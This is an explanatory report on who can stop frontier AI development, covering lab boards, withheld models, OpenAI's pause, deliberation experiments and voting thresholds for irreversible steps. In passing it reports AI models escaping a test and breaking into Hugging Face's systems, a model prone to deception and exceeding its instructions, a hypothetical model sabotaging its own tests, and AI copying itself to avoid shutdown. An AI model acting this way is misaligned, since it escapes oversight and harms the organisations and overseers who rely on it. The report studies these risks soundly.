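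The episode is also weak evidence about how well directors judge AI risk. According to the law firm's review, they dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is better evidence about the limits of a board's power. A board can have every legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still fail if the staff can rebuild the company elsewhere.

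A board that wanted to halt a dangerous project would face the same threat of a staff walkout. It could improve its chances by first preparing a detailed explanation, agreeing on a successor and winning over some senior researchers. Those researchers might be more sympathetic than they were in 2023, because hundreds of OpenAI's employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If AI systems come to do most of the research, both cautious boards and reckless chief executives could survive a walkout more easily.

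### Who controls the boards now

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls the company OpenAI Group and owns a large stake in it. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees safety throughout OpenAI.

The committee could only make recommendations when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, and Altman was one of its members (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2024 it became an independent committee of the board with authority to delay launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*). Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware during its restructuring, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

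Shareholders elect some of Anthropic's directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the others. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as five people with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the Trust's power comes from a special class of shares. These shares first let the trustees elect one of five directors, then two and finally three.

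Directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of Anthropic's board in 2026, when the company announced that Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, was joining. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry where regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

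The founders of Meta and Alphabet can outvote all other shareholders because their shares carry extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 14% of Meta's shares but has roughly 62% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each and the others carry one. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google and Google DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

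| Lab | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove them | Has anyone used the power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board chooses its own members and appoints the company's directors | The Foundation can replace the company's directors | The old board dismissed Altman in 2023. The safety committee is not known to have halted a release against managers' wishes |
| Anthropic | The Trust chooses a majority and shareholders the rest. Trustees choose new trustees after consulting Anthropic | The Trust can remove the directors it chose | The Trust has appointed directors, but is not known to have removed one or stopped a model |
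| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | In effect, Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg has voted down proposals to give every share one vote, but is not known to have used the votes to stop a model |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board, with Page and Brin holding most of the votes | In effect, Page and Brin together | They too have defeated proposals for equal voting, with no known use to stop a model |

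A founder with most of the shareholder votes could stop a project without fearing a shareholder revolt. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic can't do this as safely. But no director could overrule a founder who wanted to continue. The decision depends almost entirely on one person's judgement, so it lacks the advantage of a group decision, in which members' separate mistakes cancel out.

The trustees and the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so a board that starts out too trusting or too fearful may stay that way. They also have no large group of voters behind them. If either company's staff and investors opposed them, as OpenAI's opposed its board in 2023, they would have little to rely on beyond their legal powers.

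### Putting an expert on the board

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on training models with human feedback. He later founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on evaluating frontier models. He is only a non-voting observer at the company, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining its board as well as the charity's.

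In Dessein's model, a board delegates because it knows so little, so having an expert director weakens the case for delegating. If the committee could estimate the right delay with a typical error of eight days, it would do better to decide for itself than to delegate to an executive who always stops ten days too soon. Christiano could also ask questions that a lawyer or banker would not think of, such as whether a model could have recognised that it was being tested.

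Christiano's views probably differ from those of most executives too. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control in the near future, and has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If executives tend to be too optimistic, someone who errs toward pessimism is more useful than another optimist. But he might be too pessimistic, which is one reason for him to share the decision with other board members.

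One expert can't end the committee's dependence on OpenAI. Christiano will see the tests that the company's staff run and the reports they write, so a flaw in those tests could mislead the whole committee. The appointment also limits his work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates models. He is still a senior adviser there, but he now has to stay out of all the center's model evaluations and any other work that concerns OpenAI.

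### Withholding models and dropping promises

Anthropic's best-known decision to hold back a model came in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. They could use the model's hacking ability to find and fix flaws in their own software. Under the company's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make such decisions.

The restriction gave defenders a head start, and even a few months can be valuable to people repairing software. But because of competition, withholding one model could not have kept this capability from the world for long. Anthropic released a safer version to the public in June, and by early August OpenAI suspected that Astra had a critical level of hacking ability.

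Anthropic's other important decision that year went the opposite way. According to Axios, the company had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its safeguards, but dropped that promise in February, citing competition. Anthropic's policy requires the board to approve such changes after consulting the Trust, so the people meant to restrain the company had a part in loosening its rules.

The change may have been sensible, since a pause by one careful lab could let a careless one take the lead. But leaders made the original promise when it required little of them, and withdrew it as they got closer to the point where they might have to keep it. A promise that the same people can make and cancel gives outsiders little protection. A lab could strengthen such a promise by requiring the Trust's consent to weaken it, or by announcing changes a year before they take effect.

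### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's leaders had a similar commitment and partly kept it. Fortune notes that Astra's apparent hacking ability triggered the *Preparedness Framework*'s rule about halting development, and the July break-in at Hugging Face had already shown that the danger was real.

OpenAI's management paused reinforcement learning on the company's latest models for two weeks, while other research and product work continued. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments when it published its assessment of Astra on 1 September. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the decision to journalists.

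The direct costs were small for a company of OpenAI's size. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than 0.002% of the $852 billion at which investors valued the company in the spring. The delay to research while competitors carried on was more serious. Pachocki said it was important to start building tools for coordinating this kind of pacing "across labs and across countries".

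Outside experts gave the decision qualified approval. In eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, said the new measures were "probably enough" to stop the current generation of agents from causing harm, if OpenAI implemented them well. He was less sure how the company would keep up as its models improved. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said, "Pacing buys time, not safety," and added that a company can't improvise an effective strategy during a crisis.

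OpenAI's new rules also gave staff far below the board some power to stop work. If its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Delegating this decision makes sense because these teams know the most about what is happening, and an unnecessary pause of a few hours does little harm. It would be harder to justify letting them end a whole research programme.

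A month later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its Astra model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the new model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). The company explained that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI could still sell the original Astra, so cancelling cost it less than it would have cost a lab with nothing else to offer.

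Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that no private company should be making it. The same managers could have approved the model, and no one outside the company could have stopped them. Jackson's objection applies even when a company decides well, because the public can't rely on it to be as careful next time, especially if a rival has just overtaken it.

The known cases probably make leaders look more willing to stop than they are. Labs announce the launches they cancel, since this makes them look responsible, but seldom disclose when executives approved a launch over a colleague's objections. Four or five public decisions to hold back therefore can't show how often leaders stop when they should. An outsider would need a list of every serious internal warning and what the executives did about it to estimate that.

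### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the pace of AI development, which no lab could achieve alone. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that his essay appeared on his personal website on 12 September 2026, a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon had announced his resignation. Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

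Amodei said he had come to believe "over the last few months" that spending more on safety was not enough, and that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes his assurance that progress "will still seem fast". He also called for independent auditors and global cooperation on rules.

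This was a large change for Amodei, who had argued that a slowdown was close to impossible. He had written that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. In the new essay he asked for a slower pace rather than a halt, so the two positions are compatible, but his earlier objection still applies to any slowdown that leaves out China.

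A chief executive can publish an essay without a vote, and the leaders of three rival companies backed the general direction of this one within hours. No staff ballot or board resolution could have produced that response so fast, and only the leaders could speak for their companies. But agreeing in public required little of them and didn't commit any of them to a particular speed.

Anthropic did not stop, and its leaders would say that this is consistent with their position. Amodei has the authority to slow down only Anthropic, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company believes that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded labs in several countries to agree.

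## Does deliberation correct the faults of voting?

Deliberation is structured discussion of evidence and reasons before a group gives its judgement. It can improve a vote when some members know something important and can show it to the others, but it can make the vote worse when everyone already leans the same way and nobody has evidence against that view. Experiments have found both effects, though mostly with trivia questions or political opinions, which are very different from a decision to hand over AI research.

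### What discussion adds

Suppose a committee of four has to decide whether to continue a training run. All four know the same three findings in favour of continuing, and each knows one finding in favour of stopping that the others don't. If every finding has equal weight, they vote 4–0 to continue. If they pooled what they knew, they would see three reasons to continue and four to stop.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus found in 1985 that groups often fail to uncover one, because members mostly discuss what they all already know. A chair can reduce this problem by asking each member what they know that the others may not.

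Discussion helps most when the person who is right can prove it. Suppose 20% of a lab's staff have seen a log showing that a model sabotaged its own tests, and everyone else would vote to continue. A ballot of 105 people would almost certainly produce the wrong answer. Suppose instead that the lab divides the 105 people at random into 21 groups of five, and anyone who has seen the log can convince their group. The chance that a group includes such a person is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the chance that most of the groups reach the right answer is about 95%.

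When no one can prove which answer is right, a group may adopt the view that most of its members started with. In the earlier go/stop example, each employee voted "go" 75% of the time when going was right and 55% of the time when stopping was right. Groups of five that followed their first majority would choose "go" 90% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second, so they would be better than individuals at recognising when to go but worse at recognising when to stop.

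### Seeing other people's answers

Some experiments let people see one another's answers without letting them talk. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police recorded in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered every question five times. Between answers they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for answers close to the truth, but not for agreeing with one another.

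The students' answers converged when they could see one another's, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. When the 12 answers were ranked from lowest to highest, the truth also lay about one place further from the middle than it did when students could not see the others' answers. The students nevertheless became more confident. A manager who consulted such a group could easily mistake its confidence and close agreement for accuracy.

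But the typical student improved. The Diversity Prediction Theorem implies that if the variance of a group's answers falls and the group's error stays the same, its members must have become more accurate on average. A later reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this improvement.

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a larger experiment, which Becker first published in 2017 with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Most participants joined networks of 40, where they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise their own answer twice. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one central person had far more than the rest. A control group revised its answers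 without seeing anyone else's.

In the equal networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, but the average person's error also fell, by 23%, and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. In the centralised networks, the group moved towards the central person's answer. This made the group more accurate if that answer was in the direction of the truth, and less accurate otherwise.

The equal networks improved because people who were more accurate at the start changed their answers less. Suppose the truth is 100 and two engineers guess 100 and 140, for an average of 120. The first moves a tenth of the way towards the second, who moves halfway towards the first. Their new answers are 104 and 120, which average 112. If instead the first moves halfway and the second moves a tenth of the way, their answers become 120 and 136, and the average rises to 128.

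Sharing estimates is most useful to a lab if its more confident staff are also better informed and nobody has too much influence. If everyone hears the chief scientist's estimate first, the staff resemble a centralised network, in which one person influences the group much more than the others do.

Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the groups' accuracy. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's structure depends on how people's first answers are distributed. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* reports that when a crowd starts out biased, seeing others' answers concentrates opinion around the biased answer.

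### Talking in small groups

In a discussion, people can also explain why they chose an answer. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of discussion with a live audience of 5,180 people. Each person first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, including one about the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

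Averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave an error 49% smaller than averaging the first answers of 1,400 people. The answers of one or two groups were no better than the average of their members' first answers. When people answered a question a second time without having discussed it, averaging their second answers reduced the error by less than 3%.

Discussion made the guesses within each group more alike but moved the groups further apart. The groups therefore made different mistakes, and averaging across groups cancelled some of them out. In a follow-up experiment with 100 people, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together. They rated this description 7.7 out of 10, far higher than they rated averaging their guesses.

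A lab could copy this design by putting staff into random groups of five, keeping the groups apart and combining their answers. It would work best for factual questions where people know different things, such as how long a safeguard would hold against a skilled attacker. If every group relies on the same flawed test report, they may all repeat its mistake.

### When groups become more extreme

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie studied discussion among like-minded people. They put about 60 people in Colorado into ten groups, usually of six. Half the groups came from Boulder, a liberal city, and half from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Each group discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussion.

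The liberal groups became more liberal and most of the conservative groups more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another. Their private answers had moved too, so they were not just being polite. One likely reason is that most of the arguments people hear in a like-minded group support the side they already favour. People may also adjust their views so that the rest of the group thinks well of them.

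Navajas and colleagues found that their groups moved further apart, and they connect this with the same tendency to become more extreme. The tendency did less harm in their study because the groups were formed at random and moved in different directions, so averaging across them could correct some of the movement. Groups that start with the same leaning will tend to move in the same direction. If most people at a lab believe it is better for them to build powerful AI than to leave it to a rival, dividing them into discussion groups could strengthen that belief in every group.

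Political bias doesn't always have this effect. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Becker and colleagues in which social influence made politically biased groups more accurate and less polarised, and work by Baccini and colleagues that found the outcome depends on the strength of the bias. The Colorado result is the better guide when a lab's staff discuss among themselves what risks are acceptable. The 2019 result is more encouraging for cases where people compare estimates of a fact that someone can later check.

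### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute organised a much longer discussion, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. For eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about an existential catastrophe from AI worked with 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The worried group were all experts, recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

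They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for the evidence most likely to change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Their estimates hardly converged:

| Median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

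Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not the reason for their changes. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely, with both giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But they expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

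A single test rarely settles such a large disagreement, because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and sees a 10% chance that METR will find the dangerous ability. If finding it would raise the sceptic's estimate to 1%, not finding it should lower the estimate to about 0.02%. Even after METR found the ability, the sceptic would still be far below 20%.

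The two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. They differed over how long AI would take to far surpass people in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being.

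The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of this disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the results suggested that worried people need such arguments because they are predicting something without precedent. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it.

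Another question that could shift opinion on both sides was whether people's own peers would change their minds. This makes the views within each group less independent, and if everyone waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, a whole group could be slow to respond to new evidence.

The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how often discussion fails. But limited agreement is common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed 13 joint projects with academic opponents. The most common outcome was a deeper understanding of the problem, without a clear winner.

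The project's list of disagreements may be its most useful result for a lab. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, so it would be informative to ask the same 22 people again.

### What citizens have said about AI

Most of the recent public deliberations about AI have dealt with how people should use it and how governments should regulate it. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs "deliberative polls", in which a sample of the public reads balanced briefings, questions experts and talks in small groups. The organisers ask for participants' opinions before and after, and sometimes compare them with a control group's.

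| Event | Participants | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deliberative poll, October 2025 | 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 | Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people | A report for policymakers and the public |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 people in nationally representative samples from the US and India | How people should use AI agents | Priorities for the companies involved |
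| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | 40 people, chosen by a weighted random draw from volunteers | AI in society | 20 proposals |
| Edinburgh assembly, spring 2026 | 99 people at a one-day stakeholder event | Skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight | Recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments |

The American poll, described in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, covered AI in work, healthcare and housing, and the legal duties of companies that build and use AI. It included algorithms that make predictions and decisions, but not generative AI.

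The November forum involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. During the discussions, they were open to these uses if the agents protected privacy or had to ask for approval before completing an action. Executives from Cohere and Meta welcomed the findings, but the companies kept control of their products.

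EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the Swiss assembly recruited ordinary people. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. They received 734 answers to a questionnaire, and 177 of the respondents were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 names, adjusting the odds to balance age, sex, education and politics. The volunteers were only 2.5% of the people contacted, and they were somewhat better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The draw corrected part of this difference, but not the interest in AI that led people to volunteer.

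The 40 citizens called for a federal AI office, help for people changing careers, and labels for work made by humans. They also wanted limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". They addressed their proposals to politicians and society at large, who did not have to adopt them.

These events give only limited evidence about how discussion changes opinions. CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from a Stanford research centre, describes a controlled experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, in which people became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about specific uses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that the opinions of people who used AI and people who didn't generally moved closer together during an earlier forum that Meta held with Stanford. Neither result shows what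 people would think about a pause after hearing the arguments.

Self-selected members of Project Save the World, a campaigning organisation, did discuss a pause. According to Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations*, they thought a pause would be ideal until developers changed AI's basic design, but "for practical and economic reasons, this is unrealistic". A yes-or-no ballot would not have recorded both judgements.

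### What opinion polls add

Ordinary polls have included more direct questions about slowing AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

Since then the debate has moved on to whether AI research should stop. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, cites polls from the autumn to argue that Americans across the political spectrum now favour a pause. He writes that most, including 70% of Democrats, even support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. He adds that 40 of the 41 ballot measures on data centres in November went against the industry. Krueger campaigns for a pause, and people can vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills without wanting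 AI research to stop, but his argument also rests on the polls.

The polls and the deliberative events covered different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. Someone can want a pause in building more powerful models and still be happy for an existing one to book a flight. Polls are better at measuring what a whole population wants now. Deliberation can show what people would accept after hearing about the downsides, such as slower medical research or a rival country catching up.

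A deliberative poll on pausing could test whether support lasts through that discussion, but it would need a large sample. If opinion was evenly split and the organisers compared 202 participants with a control group of 273, a difference of less than about nine percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### Does knowing more give someone the right to decide?

Even if lab staff judged the risks better than anyone else, other people could object to being ruled by them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund wrote, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which treatment is best for a patient, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to force it on them. Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

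Estlund argues that fairness alone can't explain why people should obey a vote rather than a coin toss, since a coin toss would also treat everyone equally. He thinks democracy's authority depends partly on its tendency to make better decisions than chance.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan gives competence a larger role. He compares voters to a jury. A defendant could fairly object to a verdict if the jurors ignored the evidence or decided on a whim, and he argues that citizens can object in a similar way when incompetent people make high-stakes decisions for them. Brennan therefore considers giving more political power to people who know more, for example through extra votes or a council of experts that could veto laws but not pass them.

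Brennan's argument could justify taking the decision away from an uninformed public, but that doesn't automatically justify giving it to a lab. Somebody would first have to show that the lab's staff are competent on the question, and skill at building models is not enough. Estlund also warns that educated people may share biases that no test of knowledge would reveal. A test on machine learning would favour people who have chosen careers in AI, many of whom own shares in the companies that build it.

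Others hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. A step that might kill everyone does affect everyone, even if a worldwide vote sounds absurd for most decisions. Anthropic's roughly 5,500 staff are fewer than one in a million of the people at risk.

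Nobody can hold a world referendum before each training run, and future generations couldn't vote in one. An assembly chosen by lot can stand in for a larger public, but its members have no mandate from the people they resemble. The assembly could advise a government that voters can remove, which would give the public some control over the final decision. Citizens of other countries would still depend on their own governments to represent them.

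### Speed, secrecy and the choice of evidence

Public deliberation can be too slow for an emergency. The Swiss assembly met for four days over two weekends, after the organisers spent weeks recruiting by post. OpenAI's safety and security teams have 30 minutes to respond to a serious alarm. A standing panel could help if its members had already learned the basics and could meet within days. Citizens could also set general rules in advance for people at the company to apply in an emergency.

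AI tools may make large deliberations cheaper, and Stanford already uses an AI-assisted platform. But *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern such tools in ways that serve democracy.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with deliberation. A panel judging a dangerous model may need details that would help attackers or competitors. Its members could sign confidentiality agreements, but other citizens would then have to trust the decision without seeing the evidence. One compromise is to publish the panel's reasons and its level of agreement, and withhold only the dangerous details. A body independent of the lab should decide which details are dangerous, because the lab may also want to hide embarrassing ones.

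Whoever chooses the evidence participants see can influence the result. For the November forum, academics and non-profit organisations checked that Stanford's briefing materials were balanced and accurate. But the choice of questions can also influence the result. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both start from the premise that companies will build the agents, so even a perfectly balanced briefing on them could leave out whether to build agents at all.

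A university can have interests too. The Swiss assembly's organiser was a research centre, and one of the assembly's proposals was long-term funding for research. The citizens may well have wanted this anyway, since survey respondents trusted universities more than other institutions. Organisers could make such influence less likely by letting people with opposing views each choose some of the witnesses, and by letting the participants call other witnesses and change the question.

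### A month to negotiate the rules

A note by the research organisation Forethought proposes that governments deliberate together just as AI begins to speed up technological progress dramatically. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month when AI reached an agreed threshold. During that month it would hold an international convention to negotiate treaties for the period ahead.

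A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had reached the threshold, guided by technical tests, investment figures and economic data. The threshold should come late enough for politicians to see that rapid change is near, and early enough that AI isn't yet likely to take over and no country is far more powerful than the rest. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused in a way that outsiders could verify.

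The delegates would discuss limits on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police. Discussing these subjects together would help negotiators avoid conflicting treaties. Forethought also expects that by then AI systems could help the delegates deliberate, though the delegates would need a way to check advice from the technology they were trying to control.

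The case for fixing the date by a threshold is that AI progress is gradual, so no particular day seems like the moment to act. An agreed threshold would create such a moment and give researchers a reason to prepare treaties beforehand. A month-long pause might be short enough for the United States to keep its lead, and the delegates could extend it if needed. If the government refused, AI researchers could threaten to strike.

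One objection is that the leading country has little reason to share power. The note argues that a pause could make rivals less likely to steal models, cut off supplies or attack, and that political leaders may themselves fear losing control. Another objection is that the timing might not work. If AI progress sped up within days, the convention would start too late unless the pause began automatically. If the leading country was only a few months ahead, even a one-month pause might use up too much of its lead. A reader of the note worried that the panel might declare the start too early, or that governments might neglect gradual dangers while waiting for a sudden change that never came.

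The convention would include more of the people at risk than a vote at one lab would, but it would not give them equal power. Forethought expects the United States to have the final say, because it thinks a plan that gave other countries more power would be much harder to achieve. It calls immediate regulation the most compelling major alternative. Governments could start regulating now, without an expert panel to tell them when, but they would write the rules knowing less about what AI will be able to do.

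## How many people should have to agree before an irreversible step?

A lab should require more than a bare majority for an irreversible step if wrongly going ahead would do much more harm than wrongly waiting. The right number of votes depends on how much harm each mistake would do, how well the voters judge, and how strongly they already lean towards going ahead. A stricter rule lets fewer dangerous steps through, but it also blocks more safe ones.

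### How sure should a lab be?

Let G be the gain from going ahead if the step is safe, and L the loss if it isn't, both compared with stopping. If q is the probability that the step is safe, going ahead is better on average when q × G is larger than (1 − q) × L. Rearranging this gives:

go ahead only if q > L / (L + G)

If the loss and the gain are the same size, the lab should go ahead whenever the step is more likely safe than not. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the lab needs to be more than 99% sure the step is safe. The ratio of loss to gain is a value judgement. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify any risk of extinction would not go ahead, whatever the evidence.

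When stopping only delays the step, as it often does, G is just the benefit the lab loses by waiting. Suppose another month of tests would settle whether the step is safe but reduce the benefit by 5%. If the loss from an unsafe step is the same as before, the lab should skip the tests only if it is more than 99.95% sure the step is safe.

### From certainty to a number of votes

A group that needs 99% certainty may not need 99% of the votes. In the earlier go/stop example, each employee votes "go" 75% of the time when going is right and 55% of the time when stopping is right, and both situations are equally likely at the start. A "go" vote multiplies the odds in favour of going by 0.75/0.55, or about 1.36. A "stop" vote divides them by 0.45/0.25, or 1.8. One "stop" vote cancels about 1.9 "go" votes, because a vote against going is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who leans towards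 "go". The log-odds weights discussed earlier come from the same reasoning, but there each person's vote had the same weight in either direction.

For 101 independent voters, the odds come out as follows:

| "Go" votes out of 101 | Odds that going is right |
|---|---|
| 51 | 1 to 780,000 |
| 66 | 0.9 to 1 |
| 67 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 71 | 80 to 1 |
| 72 | 197 to 1 |

If going ahead is right, about 76 of the 101 people would normally vote "go", so a 51 to 50 vote for "go" is overwhelming evidence for stopping. If blocking a safe step is as bad as allowing a dangerous one, the best rule is to require 67 "go" votes. This rule blocks about 2% of safe steps and allows about 1.4% of dangerous ones. A simple majority rule stopped only 16% of the dangerous steps.

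If approving a dangerous step does 99 times as much harm as blocking a safe one, the best threshold is 72 votes. The lab then approves fewer than one in a thousand dangerous steps, but blocks about 16% of safe ones. This trade-off is worthwhile because keeping the threshold at 67 would make the average harm from mistakes about six times as high.

Treating a mistaken step as more harmful raises the threshold by only five votes, and the increase would still be five if 1,001 people voted (from 656 to 661). In a large group of independent voters, exactly how much worse one mistake is than the other therefore matters much less than knowing how people vote in each situation.

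Real staff share evidence, however. If correlation reduces 101 people to the equivalent of ten independent voters, even a unanimous "go" gives odds of only about 1.36¹⁰, or 22 to 1. That is 96% certainty, and the lab needs 99%, which would take 15 independent voters who all agreed. Treating a correlated group as ten separate people is only an approximation, but it shows why no approval threshold can make up for missing evidence. The lab would need evidence from outside the vote, such as a separate test that favours going by 5 to 1, which would raise the odds from a unanimous vote to about 111 to 1.

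### When nobody knows how far the voters lean

Biologists use the word quorum for the number of animals that must favour an action before the group takes it. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2018), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements*, give a general rule for setting one. A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways, by acting when one shouldn't or by failing to act when one should, and Condorcet's theorem treats both alike. For a large group of independent voters, the quorum should lie between the share who vote to act when acting is wrong and the share who do so when it is right. In the staff example, that means between 55% and 75%, so a simple majority is too low.

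In one simulation, acting was right 70% of the time, and acting wrongly was as bad as wrongly failing to act. Each individual was right about 75% of the time. Large groups that used majority rule were right only 70% of the time, because they always acted. When acting required a quorum of 75% in favor, large groups were almost certain to be right.

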